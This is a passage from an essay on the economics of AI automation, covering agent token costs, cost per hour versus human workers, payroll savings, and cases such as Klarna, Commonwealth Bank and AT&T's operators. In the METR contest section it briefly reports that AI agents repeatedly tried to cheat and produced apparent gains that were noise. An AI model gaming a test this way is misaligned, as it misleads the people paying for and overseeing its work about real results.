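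In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models repair 500 real software faults, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Even if the price per token had fallen tenfold, a firm that moved from chat to agents would pay about 120 times as much per task. Most of the cost came from text the models read rather than wrote, even though providers discount text a model has recently processed.

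The cost was also hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which stopped rising at moderate cost, and the expensive runs often reopened and edited the same files. Customers also pay for failed attempts. When the researchers asked the models to forecast their own token use, the forecasts were too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

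This unpredictability matters less for a firm with a lot of similar work. If it handles 59,000 invoices a year, the cheap and expensive ones average out, and a trial of a few hundred should give a fair estimate of the annual bill. A firm that gives an agent a dozen unusual jobs a year can't rely on this averaging.

Reading an invoice usually takes one request to a model rather than 50 rounds. The bill approaches a programmer's only if the firm also has an agent search old emails to find out why a total is wrong. Li and colleagues could treat running costs as minor for computer vision, but that assumption would be unsafe for a system built on agents.

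### Agents compared with people

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a chart from the AI evaluation non-profit METR that plots spending against the length of the software tasks a model completes half the time. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with the chart's figure of $120 for a human engineer.

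The hourly cost of running a model rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what it could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The older model o3 reached $350 an hour at its limit. An agent that costs $120 an hour and fails half the time is much more expensive than an engineer, because the firm also pays for the failed attempts and has to identify them.

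Ord doubts the figures for the OpenAI models because METR estimated their prices from an earlier, more expensive model. The true costs could be several times lower. His method may also overstate the cost of a typical task, because a budget large enough to reach a given task length has to cover the most expensive successes, and most tasks of that length will need less.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On a difficult mathematics test, one model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to answer about 27% of the questions correctly. By December, a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. The five- to tenfold estimate relies on benchmarks, where small models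 trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better than they are.

The objection is convincing for routine work, because a firm that wants to sort invoices needs a fixed level of ability and can wait for the price to fall or use last year's model. A research laboratory that always wants the best model benefits much less from falling prices.

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) gives another reason why agents suit short tasks. Suppose an agent has an even chance of getting through each hour of work without a mistake that forces it to start again. It needs two attempts on average to complete a one-hour task, 16 for a four-hour task and 256 for an eight-hour task, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to the hours. Under these assumptions, a tenfold price cut adds little more than three hours to the length of task worth giving to the agent. The model is rough, and a firm can do better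 by checking a long job at intermediate points so that the agent doesn't have to redo all of it after a mistake. Most routine cases take minutes, which is well within the range where agents are cheap.

METR (2026) has since proposed a direct comparison, the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money until spending reaches that level, after which people achieve more. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500.

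Six runs by AI agents, each with a budget of about $10,000, had horizons between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, the gains were random noise. Without the retest, a buyer would have counted those runs as successes despite paying for no improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models repeatedly tried to cheat and that METR did not test the newest ones.

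METR explains the contest result by saying that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further spending on them yields smaller and smaller gains. This doesn't apply to invoices, because the thousandth is about as easy as the first. A system that processes the first invoice for less than a clerk would cost will usually do the same for the thousandth.

### The token bills of 2026

Uber's engineers used up the company's entire 2026 AI budget in about four months, mainly on the coding tool Claude Code, according to a report by The Information cited in Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (2026). In June, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. TechCrunch first reported the limit, which Landymore describes in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). Shortly before, an Uber executive had said that the productivity gains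 were not clear enough to match the cost.

Other companies had similar surprises. In *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), one executive estimated that token spending had grown from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. The computing bill of Bryan Catanzaro's team at Nvidia exceeds the team's pay, but it may include research as well as the use of AI assistants.

Each of these bills comes mostly from engineers and other technical staff who use AI in their own work. The companies still employ them, so they pay for the tokens on top of salaries. An employer therefore can't use these bills to judge whether a system that takes over a clerk's work costs more than the clerk. Engineers can also always give an agent another experiment to run, whereas an accounts office needs only enough AI to process the invoices it receives.

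The comparison depends heavily on pay. Uber's cap is $18,000 a year, which is about 9% of the cost of a $200,000 engineer but more than a third of a $48,000 salary. An agent that is cheap for an engineering department could easily be too expensive for an accounts office if it used as many tokens there.

Mohen and Cohen (2026) estimate in *Our AI agent experience* that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month. They cite Accenture's finding that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined.

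Both men run companies with an interest in AI, and they argue against limits on its use. Their best example is a website for which an agency had quoted $60,000. Three employees built it in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $47 an hour, their time would add about $3,400, so the saving is still large. But building the website was a one-time job, and the example leaves out the cost of maintaining it.

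### How much business customers care about token prices

Token prices do not seem to be the main obstacle to automation, because businesses often use AI for tasks that need many tokens. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between Anthropic's models and the software of its business customers, who pay by the token. Programming and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up a much larger share of use.

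Customers may use AI more for expensive tasks because those tasks are the most valuable, or the ones the models do best. When the researchers compared tasks in the same broad occupational group and allowed for how people worked with the AI, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. If this relationship were causal, a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%, and the total bill would fall by about 7%. Cheaper tokens alone would then not explain the bills of 2026, and the move to agents is a better explanation.

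The sample contains only firms that had already decided to pay, so it excludes those that found the price too high. Each record also covers only a single request and reply, so the data don't show the total cost of an agent's work over many rounds. Anthropic also sells tokens, so it has an interest in the conclusion that price matters little. The finding is still reasonable evidence that something other than token prices held back most of these customers. Appel and her co-authors suggest that one obstacle is the expense of collecting and organising the information a model needs, which is largely a fixed cost.

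### A customer's complaint

Replies to customer complaints were among the shortest outputs in Anthropic's data, at roughly 40% of the average length. Suppose an employee spends five minutes on a complaint, at a cost of $3.92. If an AI system uses 20,000 tokens on the same complaint, computing costs ten cents at $5 per million tokens, a price within the $2–$8 range that Mohen and Cohen give. The system would have to use about 780,000 tokens to cost as much as the employee.

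The computing is cheap, but the savings depend on how many complaints the system resolves. If it resolves 60% and employees handle the rest, the average cost is about $1.67 per complaint, a saving of $2.25. One mistaken refund of $100 in every 50 complaints would add $2 to the average cost and remove nearly all of that saving. A firm can also overstate its savings by counting every closed chat as resolved, since some of those customers will phone the next day and need an employee.

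These figures are estimated from list prices and assumed success rates, not measured in a call centre. If they are roughly right, a company deciding whether to automate customer service should pay more attention to the resolution rate and the cost of mistakes than to token prices, unless it plans to use agents that investigate each complaint at length.

### When computing power has better uses

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has a different reason to expect people to keep some kinds of work. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his model of an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people do. Computing power is scarce in this economy, so it goes to "bottleneck" work essential for growth, such as producing energy and advancing science. Customer support, hospitality and design are "supplementary", and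 much of that work may stay with people because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

Restrepo's argument depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. It would hold even if systems cost nothing to design and maintain, and it applies to an employer of 100,000 people as much as to a bakery. The argument about custom systems depends on fixed cost, so it applies mainly to small amounts of work. Selling one system to thousands of firms could solve the bakery's problem by spreading the fixed cost, but it would not free any computing power for Restrepo's bottlenecks.

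A firm that runs AI on its own processors needs to include opportunity cost in its calculation, because, as *DICOMPUTE* points out, equipment it already owns is not free if it could do another task. A firm that buys tokens doesn't need to add this cost, since the market price should already reflect what other customers would pay for the same computing. At ten cents a complaint, however, today's prices give little sign that computing is too valuable to use for customer support.

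## How much of the salary bill is saved

The firm saves the $2.25 on each complaint only if it pays its employees for fewer hours. Most employers pay people by the position, not by the hour, so payroll can fall by much less than the estimated value of the time a system saves.

### From hours to posts

Suppose ten clerks earn $48,000 a year each and a new system saves each of them a tenth of their time. The total time saved equals one clerk's full-time work, worth $48,000 a year. If the clerks share an office, the firm can cut one post, and the other nine will be as busy as before. If the firm keeps all ten, it saves no pay, although the clerks may do better work or make fewer mistakes.

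If the same ten clerks each work at a different site, every site still needs its clerk. To save on salaries, the firm could shorten everyone's hours, if the clerks accept less pay, or move the work to one office, which also costs money.

Uneven demand can prevent the saving even within one office. A payroll team might need ten people in the last week of the month and seven in the other weeks. If the system saves time mainly in the quiet weeks, the firm still has to employ ten. Some work also needs two people present, such as counting the cash in a vault. A machine that cuts the count from an hour to half an hour frees time for both, but the firm still pays two people to be there.

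Employers can mostly cut only whole posts. If a system saves a tenth of staff time, an office of nine can cut no posts, while an office of 100 can cut ten. This adds to the disadvantage that small employers already face from the system's fixed cost.

### What reduces the saving

Systems tend to take over the easy cases and leave the slow ones to people. In a hypothetical firm, 20 clerks process invoices at a labour cost of $70,000 each, including benefits. Half of the invoices take four minutes and half take eight, so a system that handles all the quick ones saves only a third of the clerks' time. The firm then needs someone to check the system's output, and a few months later it finds that it has cut too many jobs and hires one clerk back.

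| | Posts saved | Labour cost saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all cases, as the sales pitch might count it | 10 | $700,000 |
| Working time those cases took | 6.7 | $467,000 |
| Whole posts the firm can cut | 6 | $420,000 |
| After adding one person to supervise the system | 5 | $350,000 |
| After hiring one clerk back | 4 | $280,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show how a project can become unprofitable without any change in its technology. The full system in the 2024 MIT study has to replace $631,000 of labour a year to be worth building. The $700,000 would justify it, but the $280,000 would cover only the bare-bones system. Severance of three months' labour cost for each of the six clerks would take another $105,000, leaving $175,000 in the first year.

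The cost of lost know-how is harder to estimate. A clerk who knows that a certain supplier always bills twice may be gone by the time the new system processes that supplier's invoices. Canada's government had this problem on a large scale after it dismissed experienced pay advisers. A researcher at Visier told TechTarget that companies often fail to model the costs that appear after layoffs, though Visier sells software for analysing workforces and so has an interest in the warning. Surveys in which managers regret AI layoffs deserve similar caution, especially if a company with something to sell paid for them. How managers feel about a layoff also doesn't show whether it saved money.

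### What raises the saving

A firm can avoid severance by waiting for people to leave, though the saving comes later. If 15% of the 20 clerks leave each year, the firm can drop six posts in about two years.

A system that replaces night cover can save far more paid hours than staff spend on calls. Keeping one person by a phone from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. every day takes 84 hours a week, or 2.1 full-time workers, even if hardly anybody calls. A system that can handle those few calls saves two salaries. This is an exception to the rule that a custom system needs a lot of cases to justify its cost, but the saving disappears if the firm still has to keep someone awake for emergencies.

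Growth can also turn saved time into money. If a firm has 20 clerks and its invoices increase by 10% a year, it will need about 32 clerks in five years. A system that handles the extra invoices saves 12 salaries, and nobody loses a job. But this saving depends on the forecast. If the extra invoices never arrive, the firm would not have hired the 12 clerks anyway, so it has paid for the system without saving their salaries.

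TechTarget describes a hospital where nurses spent 20% of their time on insurers' paperwork until AI took it over. An analyst compared the effect to hiring 20% more nurses. If the paperwork disappeared completely, the nurses' time for patients would rise from 80% to 100% of the working day, an increase of 25%. The nurses spent the freed time on their patients, so the hospital saved only the salaries of any extra nurses it would otherwise have hired. A hospital with no budget for extra nurses would save nothing, even if its patients were much better off.

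### Saved time in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) looked for effects of AI chatbots on pay and working hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including marketing, teaching and IT support. They then linked the answers to official records up to December 2024 and compared how pay and hours changed for people who did and didn't use chatbots.

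*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the study's first version, found an average time saving of 3%, or about an hour a week. But where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided tools and training, one in five users saved over an hour on each day they used a chatbot, according to a 2026 summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

Neither pay nor recorded hours changed measurably, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. A later abstract reports the same for heavy users and for workplaces that had invested a lot in AI. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, some of which existed only because of AI. About 35% of these new tasks involved reviewing AI output or checking that it complied with rules, supervisory work that reduces the saving.

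If employers had cut chatbot users' hours by all the time saved, those hours would have fallen by about 3%. The study can rule out a fall that large, but not a smaller one. It is less informative about whole workplaces, where the total time saved is below 3% because some people don't use chatbots, and it could miss a few lost jobs there.

The study covers chatbots that people use in their own jobs, and its records end before AI agents became common. A firm that buys a custom system to cut jobs might convert more of the saved time into money. The Danish results are still good evidence against treating reported time savings multiplied by wages as money saved.

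### Employment in exposed occupations in 2026

The best recent evidence on employment comes from US payroll records that run to June 2026. In these records, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job losses associated with AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in occupations highly exposed to AI, while it has grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

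The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. If AI is the cause, much of employers' saving comes from hiring fewer people. They avoid severance pay and keep the staff with the most know-how, but they save less per post because new recruits are usually the lowest-paid employees.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

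Other results are mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. A Brookings review of recent research finds the evidence inconclusive. An Australian government report from July 2026 found no large-scale job losses from AI, though clerical and other exposed jobs were growing more slowly, according to Michael West Media's *Fraud, job cuts and productivity*. These studies count jobs across an economy, so they can't show whether the firms that cut posts saved more than they spent.

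### Klarna

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is probably the best-known firm to have replaced customer-service work with AI. Klarna (2024) announced in February that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve the year's profit by $40 million.

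Those figures work out to about $57,000 per agent and, if chat volume stayed the same, $1.45 per chat. They also imply that an agent would have spent only about three minutes on each chat, although customers used to wait 11 minutes for a resolution. The claim is plausible if agents handled several chats at once.

The 700 was an estimate of work, so we can't infer from it how many people left. The agents were contractors, according to *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Klarna's investors. This makes the saving more believable, because a company can usually order less work from a contractor without paying severance or finding other work for its staff.

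CX Dive reports that in May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a human, and that the company began hiring for what he called an "Uber type" workforce. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes agents who are recruited from Klarna's own customers and log in on demand. Klarna can use such agents to cover busy hours without paying for a full team in quiet ones.

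Siemiatkowski disagreed with the many headlines that treated the hiring as proof that the AI had failed, and said it was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and put its savings at $60 million. If that was a yearly figure, it came to about $70,000 per agent. If it was the total since launch, the saving was about $33 million a year, less than Klarna had forecast for 2024.

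Klarna's accounts are consistent with a lasting saving. In its February 2026 results, Klarna reported that revenue had grown by 104% since late 2022, while operating expenses had fallen by 8% and headcount by 49%. A hiring freeze contributed to the smaller workforce. Fortune (2024) reported that the total wage bill was shrinking, but that Siemiatkowski had promised staff part of the gains through faster pay rises.

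The customer-service assistant doesn't account for all of this. Companies don't normally include outside contractors in headcount, so the 49% probably leaves out the 700 agents. In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna's revenue grew by 12% and its net loss narrowed. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributes the better results to higher payment volume and slower growth in transaction costs.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

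Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, started using an AI "voice bot" on its customer phone line in June 2025. The bot identified each caller's problem and transferred them to a suitable specialist if needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

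A few weeks later the bank reversed the 45 cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The union said calls were increasing, and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank apologised and let the staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

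Anyone checking the bank's own figures might have doubted that the bot could do the work of 45 people. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so each of those calls would have had to take 51 minutes to account for all their time. Even if staff spent only half of their paid hours on calls, the average would have to be over 25 minutes, which is very long for the simple queries a bot can handle. If calls took ten minutes and staff spent half their hours on them, the reduction would equal the work of about 18 people. The bot may also have shortened the remaining calls by sending people to the right specialist, but it would have had to save a lot of time that way to make up the difference.

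The 45 posts were also less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff. A small rise in calls could cancel a saving of that size, so a few weeks of data were too little to justify permanent cuts. ITPro advises waiting a few months after introducing a bot before starting redundancies. The bank also had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division, so it might have saved some salaries by moving staff it no longer needed on the phones into those roles.

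Commonwealth Bank has since continued to automate. In May 2026 its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said that "some work will be done by smaller teams" (*Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out*, The Star, 2026). A month later the bank announced that it would spend A$140 million on its branches and customer support, including extra staff. *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a plan to leave routine queries to AI while people help with matters such as scams and home loans. Much of the money will go on branch layouts and technology, so not all of it is a cost of automation.

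By September, the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut at the bank during the year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Many were in technology rather than customer service. The bank said more than 500 people whose roles were cut had moved to other jobs there. If both counts cover the same cuts, about half the people affected were still on the payroll, and the bank saved a salary only when one of them filled a post it would otherwise have hired for.

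Offshoring makes the saving even harder to attribute. The union has accused the bank of readvertising similar roles in India, which the bank denies. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports the union's estimate that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs disappeared in two years, many because banks moved the work abroad or gave it to AI. When a bank moves a post to a country with lower pay, the saving comes from the difference in wages.

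### Why Klarna kept more of its saving

Klarna is the closest of these cases to a lasting saving, although most of the evidence comes from Klarna itself, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public in 2024. It had the advantage of a much larger volume of work. The $40 million benefit it expected was 63 times what the full system in the MIT study must save each year, so even if Klarna had overstated the benefit tenfold, it could have paid for such a system six times over.

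Klarna's queries were probably less varied too. Its customers mostly ask about purchases and payments, while a bank's callers may be dealing with a mortgage or fraud. Klarna's assistant also completed many chats by itself, whereas Commonwealth Bank's voice bot mainly sorted calls, and a person still had to take the ones it passed on.

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both relied on OpenAI's general models, so access to a shared product doesn't explain the difference. Commonwealth Bank used them for the messaging in its app, which it credited with a 40% drop in call volumes over one financial year, according to iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities*.

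A smaller firm might not get the same result from the same models. At Klarna's $1.45 a chat, a firm would need to automate about 435,000 chats a year to pay for the full MIT system. A firm with a hundredth of Klarna's volume would have about 276,000, and would lose money even if every hour saved reduced its salary bill.

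## Why breadth of use and plentiful data matter

Klarna's customers ask a few kinds of question millions of times a year, but most routine work is less uniform. Several people who build AI systems, invest in them or write about them have argued that this limits where automation pays. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A custom system has a large fixed cost.
2. Many tasks differ from one workplace to the next, so each workplace needs its own version of the system.
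3. Each version has few workers to replace and few examples to learn from.
4. Automation therefore pays mainly where one system can serve many users and learn from a lot of data.

The MIT figures support the claim about fixed cost, at least for systems that engineers build by hand. The claims about variety and data are easier to dispute, especially now that general models can follow written instructions.

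### Ten thousand small projects

In *How To Unlock AI Value*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a few very large machine-learning projects, such as a search engine or an advertising system, that can be worth over $1 billion and employ hundreds of engineers. He contrasts them with a long tail of perhaps 10,000 projects worth $1 million to $5 million each. These need separate models because every factory has its own products and defects, and every hospital codes patient records in its own way. In a talk described in MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, Ng said that tens of thousands of these projects were "sitting around" and that he couldn't hire 10,000 engineers to build them.

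Ten thousand such projects would be worth $10–50 billion in total. Ng doesn't say over what period. If he means the whole life of each system, the full MIT system, at about $2.9 million over five years, would lose money on the smallest projects and make money on the largest. The bare-bones system, at $723,000, would make money on all of them, so a cheaper way to build would make much of Ng's long tail profitable.

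Staffing would still be a problem. At $200,000 per engineer, the upkeep budget for a bare-bones system covers about 0.6 of an engineer, so maintaining 10,000 systems would take about 6,000 engineers.

Ng proposes software that lets a factory's own staff label the images and train the model. His company, Landing AI, sells such software, and he made the argument in a letter announcing that the company had raised $57 million. He has a financial interest in the remedy, but his account of the problem fits Li and colleagues' finding that almost no firm can afford a vision system of its own.

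### Rare cases and local problems

In *Taming the Tail*, Casado and Bornstein (2020) of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz looked at the same problem from the seller's side. They asked dozens of machine-learning teams why AI companies often had lower profit margins than ordinary software companies. They attribute the lower margins to rare cases, which a model learns less well because it seldom sees each one, but which together can make up half or more of its inputs. Developers keep collecting data and retraining the model to cover these cases, and may need ten times as much data for a result that seems twice as good.

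The cost of handling rare cases depends on whether customers share them. In fraud detection and data entry they mostly do, so a seller can solve each case once for every customer. In other work, each customer has its own rare cases. Casado and Bornstein describe a music-streaming company that needed a separate playlist model for each country, and sellers of factory software that often ended up with one model per customer or even per assembly line. For those sellers, each new customer requires more development work, so having many customers reduces the cost of each system much less.

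Some problems that seem specific to one workplace or customer are shared by many. Cloudflare, which protects websites, failed to identify automated visitors with a single model. Its engineers then sorted the visitors into six or seven types and trained a model for each, and those models work across a large part of the internet. A marketing start-up merged thousands of customer-specific models into one that was much cheaper to retrain. The number of workplaces therefore overstates how many different systems they need.

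### The biologist and the macrophages

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies the argument to small tasks within a single job. He describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it.

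Patel doesn't deny that such a model is possible, but he objects that it would suit only the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need another model. He says "It's not net-productive to build a custom training pipeline" for each task. People are worth hiring because they can learn a small task from an explanation and some practice, then move on to the next one.

Suppose a laboratory assistant does 40 small tasks and spends 50 hours a year on each. At the average US labour cost of $47 an hour, each task is worth $2,350 a year, or about $10,700 over five years in present value. A bare-bones system that does one task would break even only if about 68 laboratories shared it, and replacing the whole job would take 40 such systems.

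Nearly all the expense in this case would be engineering, and data would add little. If the biologist needed ten seconds to label each dot, the 640 examples that the MIT equation requires for 92% accuracy would take less than two hours. The 29,000 examples for 95% would take about 80 hours, more than the assistant spends on the task in a year, but would cost less than $4,000 at the same labour rate.

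Patel thinks the main obstacle is the abilities that models lack, rather than cost or slow adoption. He calls the slow-adoption explanation a "cope" and argues that firms would take on AI faster than they hire people if it could learn on the job. Learning on the job would also remove much of the fixed cost. Someone has to build a system for the macrophages because the model can't pick up the task from the biologist as an assistant would. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

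### Separate models or only instructions

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that varied work needs separate systems. Two offices that treat credit notes differently don't need two models if one model can follow two sets of instructions. The general models that Gómez and Sánchez tested handled unfamiliar electricity bills after seeing only three worked examples, which any firm that receives invoices can supply.

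Instructions work best when somebody can describe how workplaces differ and the model already has the underlying skill. An approval limit or an accounting code is easy to write down, but a biologist may recognise a macrophage without being able to explain how.

Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They doubt that the developer of a general model would ever have enough pictures of one firm's products. The model would therefore probably identify the parts poorly from its training alone. The manufacturer could give it the firm's illustrated catalogue with each photograph, but would have to test this on real photographs to find out whether it works well enough.

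Sometimes the workplace has no consistent rule to pass on. Ng points out that trained inspectors can disagree about whether a pill is "chipped" or "scratched". A firm has to hold meetings to settle such disagreements whether it trains a model or writes instructions, and it spends the same amount on them in both cases.

Instructions can remove much of the cost of collecting data and training a model, but a firm still has to write and test them, connect the model to its records and revise everything when a procedure changes. Those costs recur at every workplace, even if all of them use the same model.

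### When the examples do not exist

Ng once built a face-recognition system from about 350 million images. When he asked manufacturers how many pictures they had of each defect they wanted to detect, the most common answer was 50 or fewer. A factory that has made only 50 defective phones can't buy more pictures of them.

The amount of data a factory needs depends on the accuracy it requires. According to the MIT equation, 50 pictures of a defect and 50 of sound products would give an accuracy of about 90%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 times as many pictures. A factory that wants a rough first check before a person inspects the product could manage with the pictures it has, but one that makes brake parts probably couldn't.

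The equation is rough and leaves out how well a firm chooses its examples. Ng argues that 50 images can be much more useful if they are carefully selected and consistently labeled. A better general model would also help, since it would start with more knowledge relevant to the task.

Patel's later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares how much data people and models need. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times what that person takes in.

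Larger models need less data, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. The scaling laws he uses have separate terms for data and model size, like the one in Li and colleagues' study. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so its developer could accept a larger data term for the same performance. Patel calculates that this would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

He doesn't conclude that AI will fail commercially. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, but they can spread the cost over billions of uses. If the examples for one skill cost $2 million, that comes to a fifth of a cent per use over a billion uses, compared with $2,000 per use over 1,000.

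Whether a task is worth automating depends on how common it is among all the model's users, not how often one firm does it. An office with one clerk can have AI read its invoices because millions of other offices have invoices too. This lets small employers automate some work that otherwise only large ones could, but it doesn't help with tasks that few workplaces share.

### Replies to Patel

Several respondents question whether a model needs training for each task. One of Patel's readers objects that scaling laws are an unfair basis for comparing models with people, because they measure how well a model predicts the next token, which people do badly. The same reader suggests that models may need less material than people to learn a language "in context", meaning from text in the instructions without further training.

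Nathan Lambert replied to an earlier essay by Patel in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argued that language models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and that they can be useful without being drop-in replacements for people.

A reader of Patel's December essay argued that agents with good enough in-context learning could keep notes on a new workplace and learn the job as they worked. When notes weren't enough, thousands of copies of a model could work together to identify a missing skill, collect the data and build the training system. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies gathering it, they could still learn faster.

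Pooling what many copies of an AI learn wouldn't work for skills they can't practise in many places at once, such as winning a war. The same limit applies, less severely, to one laboratory's slides. Copies working in 1,000 laboratories would learn a lot about macrophages, but only the copies in that laboratory would see how it prepares its slides. If the general skill were strong enough, a few examples from that laboratory might be sufficient.

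*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 commentary, disputes an assumption it attributes to Patel, that AI learns a task only from examples of that task. If training on many tasks also produces general skills, the number of examples available for each small task is a poor predictor of what a model can do.

The success with unfamiliar electricity bills supports this objection for text. None of these replies includes a test on a task like the biologist's, where the difference between workplaces is visual and hard to describe. They also contain little about the cost of connecting a model to a workplace and checking its results, which remains even if the model learns instantly.

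### AT&T's telephone operators

AT&T was slow to automate the work of its telephone operators, who would seem an ideal group to replace. They connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards, and by the 1920s they made up over half the workforce of what was then the largest employer in the United States. Almon Strowger had invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or replace its last local operators until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why it took so long.

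The early equipment was part of the reason. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that automatic switching did not save much money or improve service. By 1917 the technology had improved enough for the company to recommend it for large cities, where engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70–80%.

The operators' work was also tied to almost everything else the company did. They timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial could send only digits, so AT&T put letters on it.

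Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain how connections between tasks delay automation. Every activity in a firm involves its own task and a central task shared by all activities, such as connecting calls. An activity's cost starts at 1. Automating each task reduces the cost by α/2, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, reduces it by β.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when both tasks are done by hand. Automating only the central task raises the cost to 0.90, because the two tasks no longer fit together. Automating both lowers it to 0.65. A firm that automated one task at a time would see its costs rise and might stop, although automating both would save 24% before the cost of the equipment.

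These obstacles explain much of the delay before 1919, but not why the rest of the network took another 59 years. Dial covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross used newspaper reports and company records to date each city's change to dial, and found that the timing was strongly related to the city's size.

| US cities in the sample, by population in 1910 | Share at least partly automatic by 1940 |
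|---|---|
| 50 largest | 98% |
| 51st to 100th | 79% |
| 101st to 500th | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

The number of possible connections in a telephone exchange grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. An exchange with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible connections, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. Manual switchboards became very hard to run in large cities, but they worked well in small towns, where automation could save little.

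AT&T could spread the cost of designing a switch over the whole country, but it had to pay for equipment, installation and training again in every town. Santa Catalina Island, for example, had only about 2,000 people over whom to spread those local costs. AT&T's total size was therefore a poor guide to where automation saved money. A shared AI system has the same problem if each customer needs its own connections, data and tests.

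Small exchanges weren't always the last to automate, however. A few independent telephone companies bought Strowger's switches early, especially for rural areas where they struggled to staff a switchboard day and night. These switches replaced operators who spent most of their time waiting for calls, as an automated system does when it covers a quiet phone line at night.

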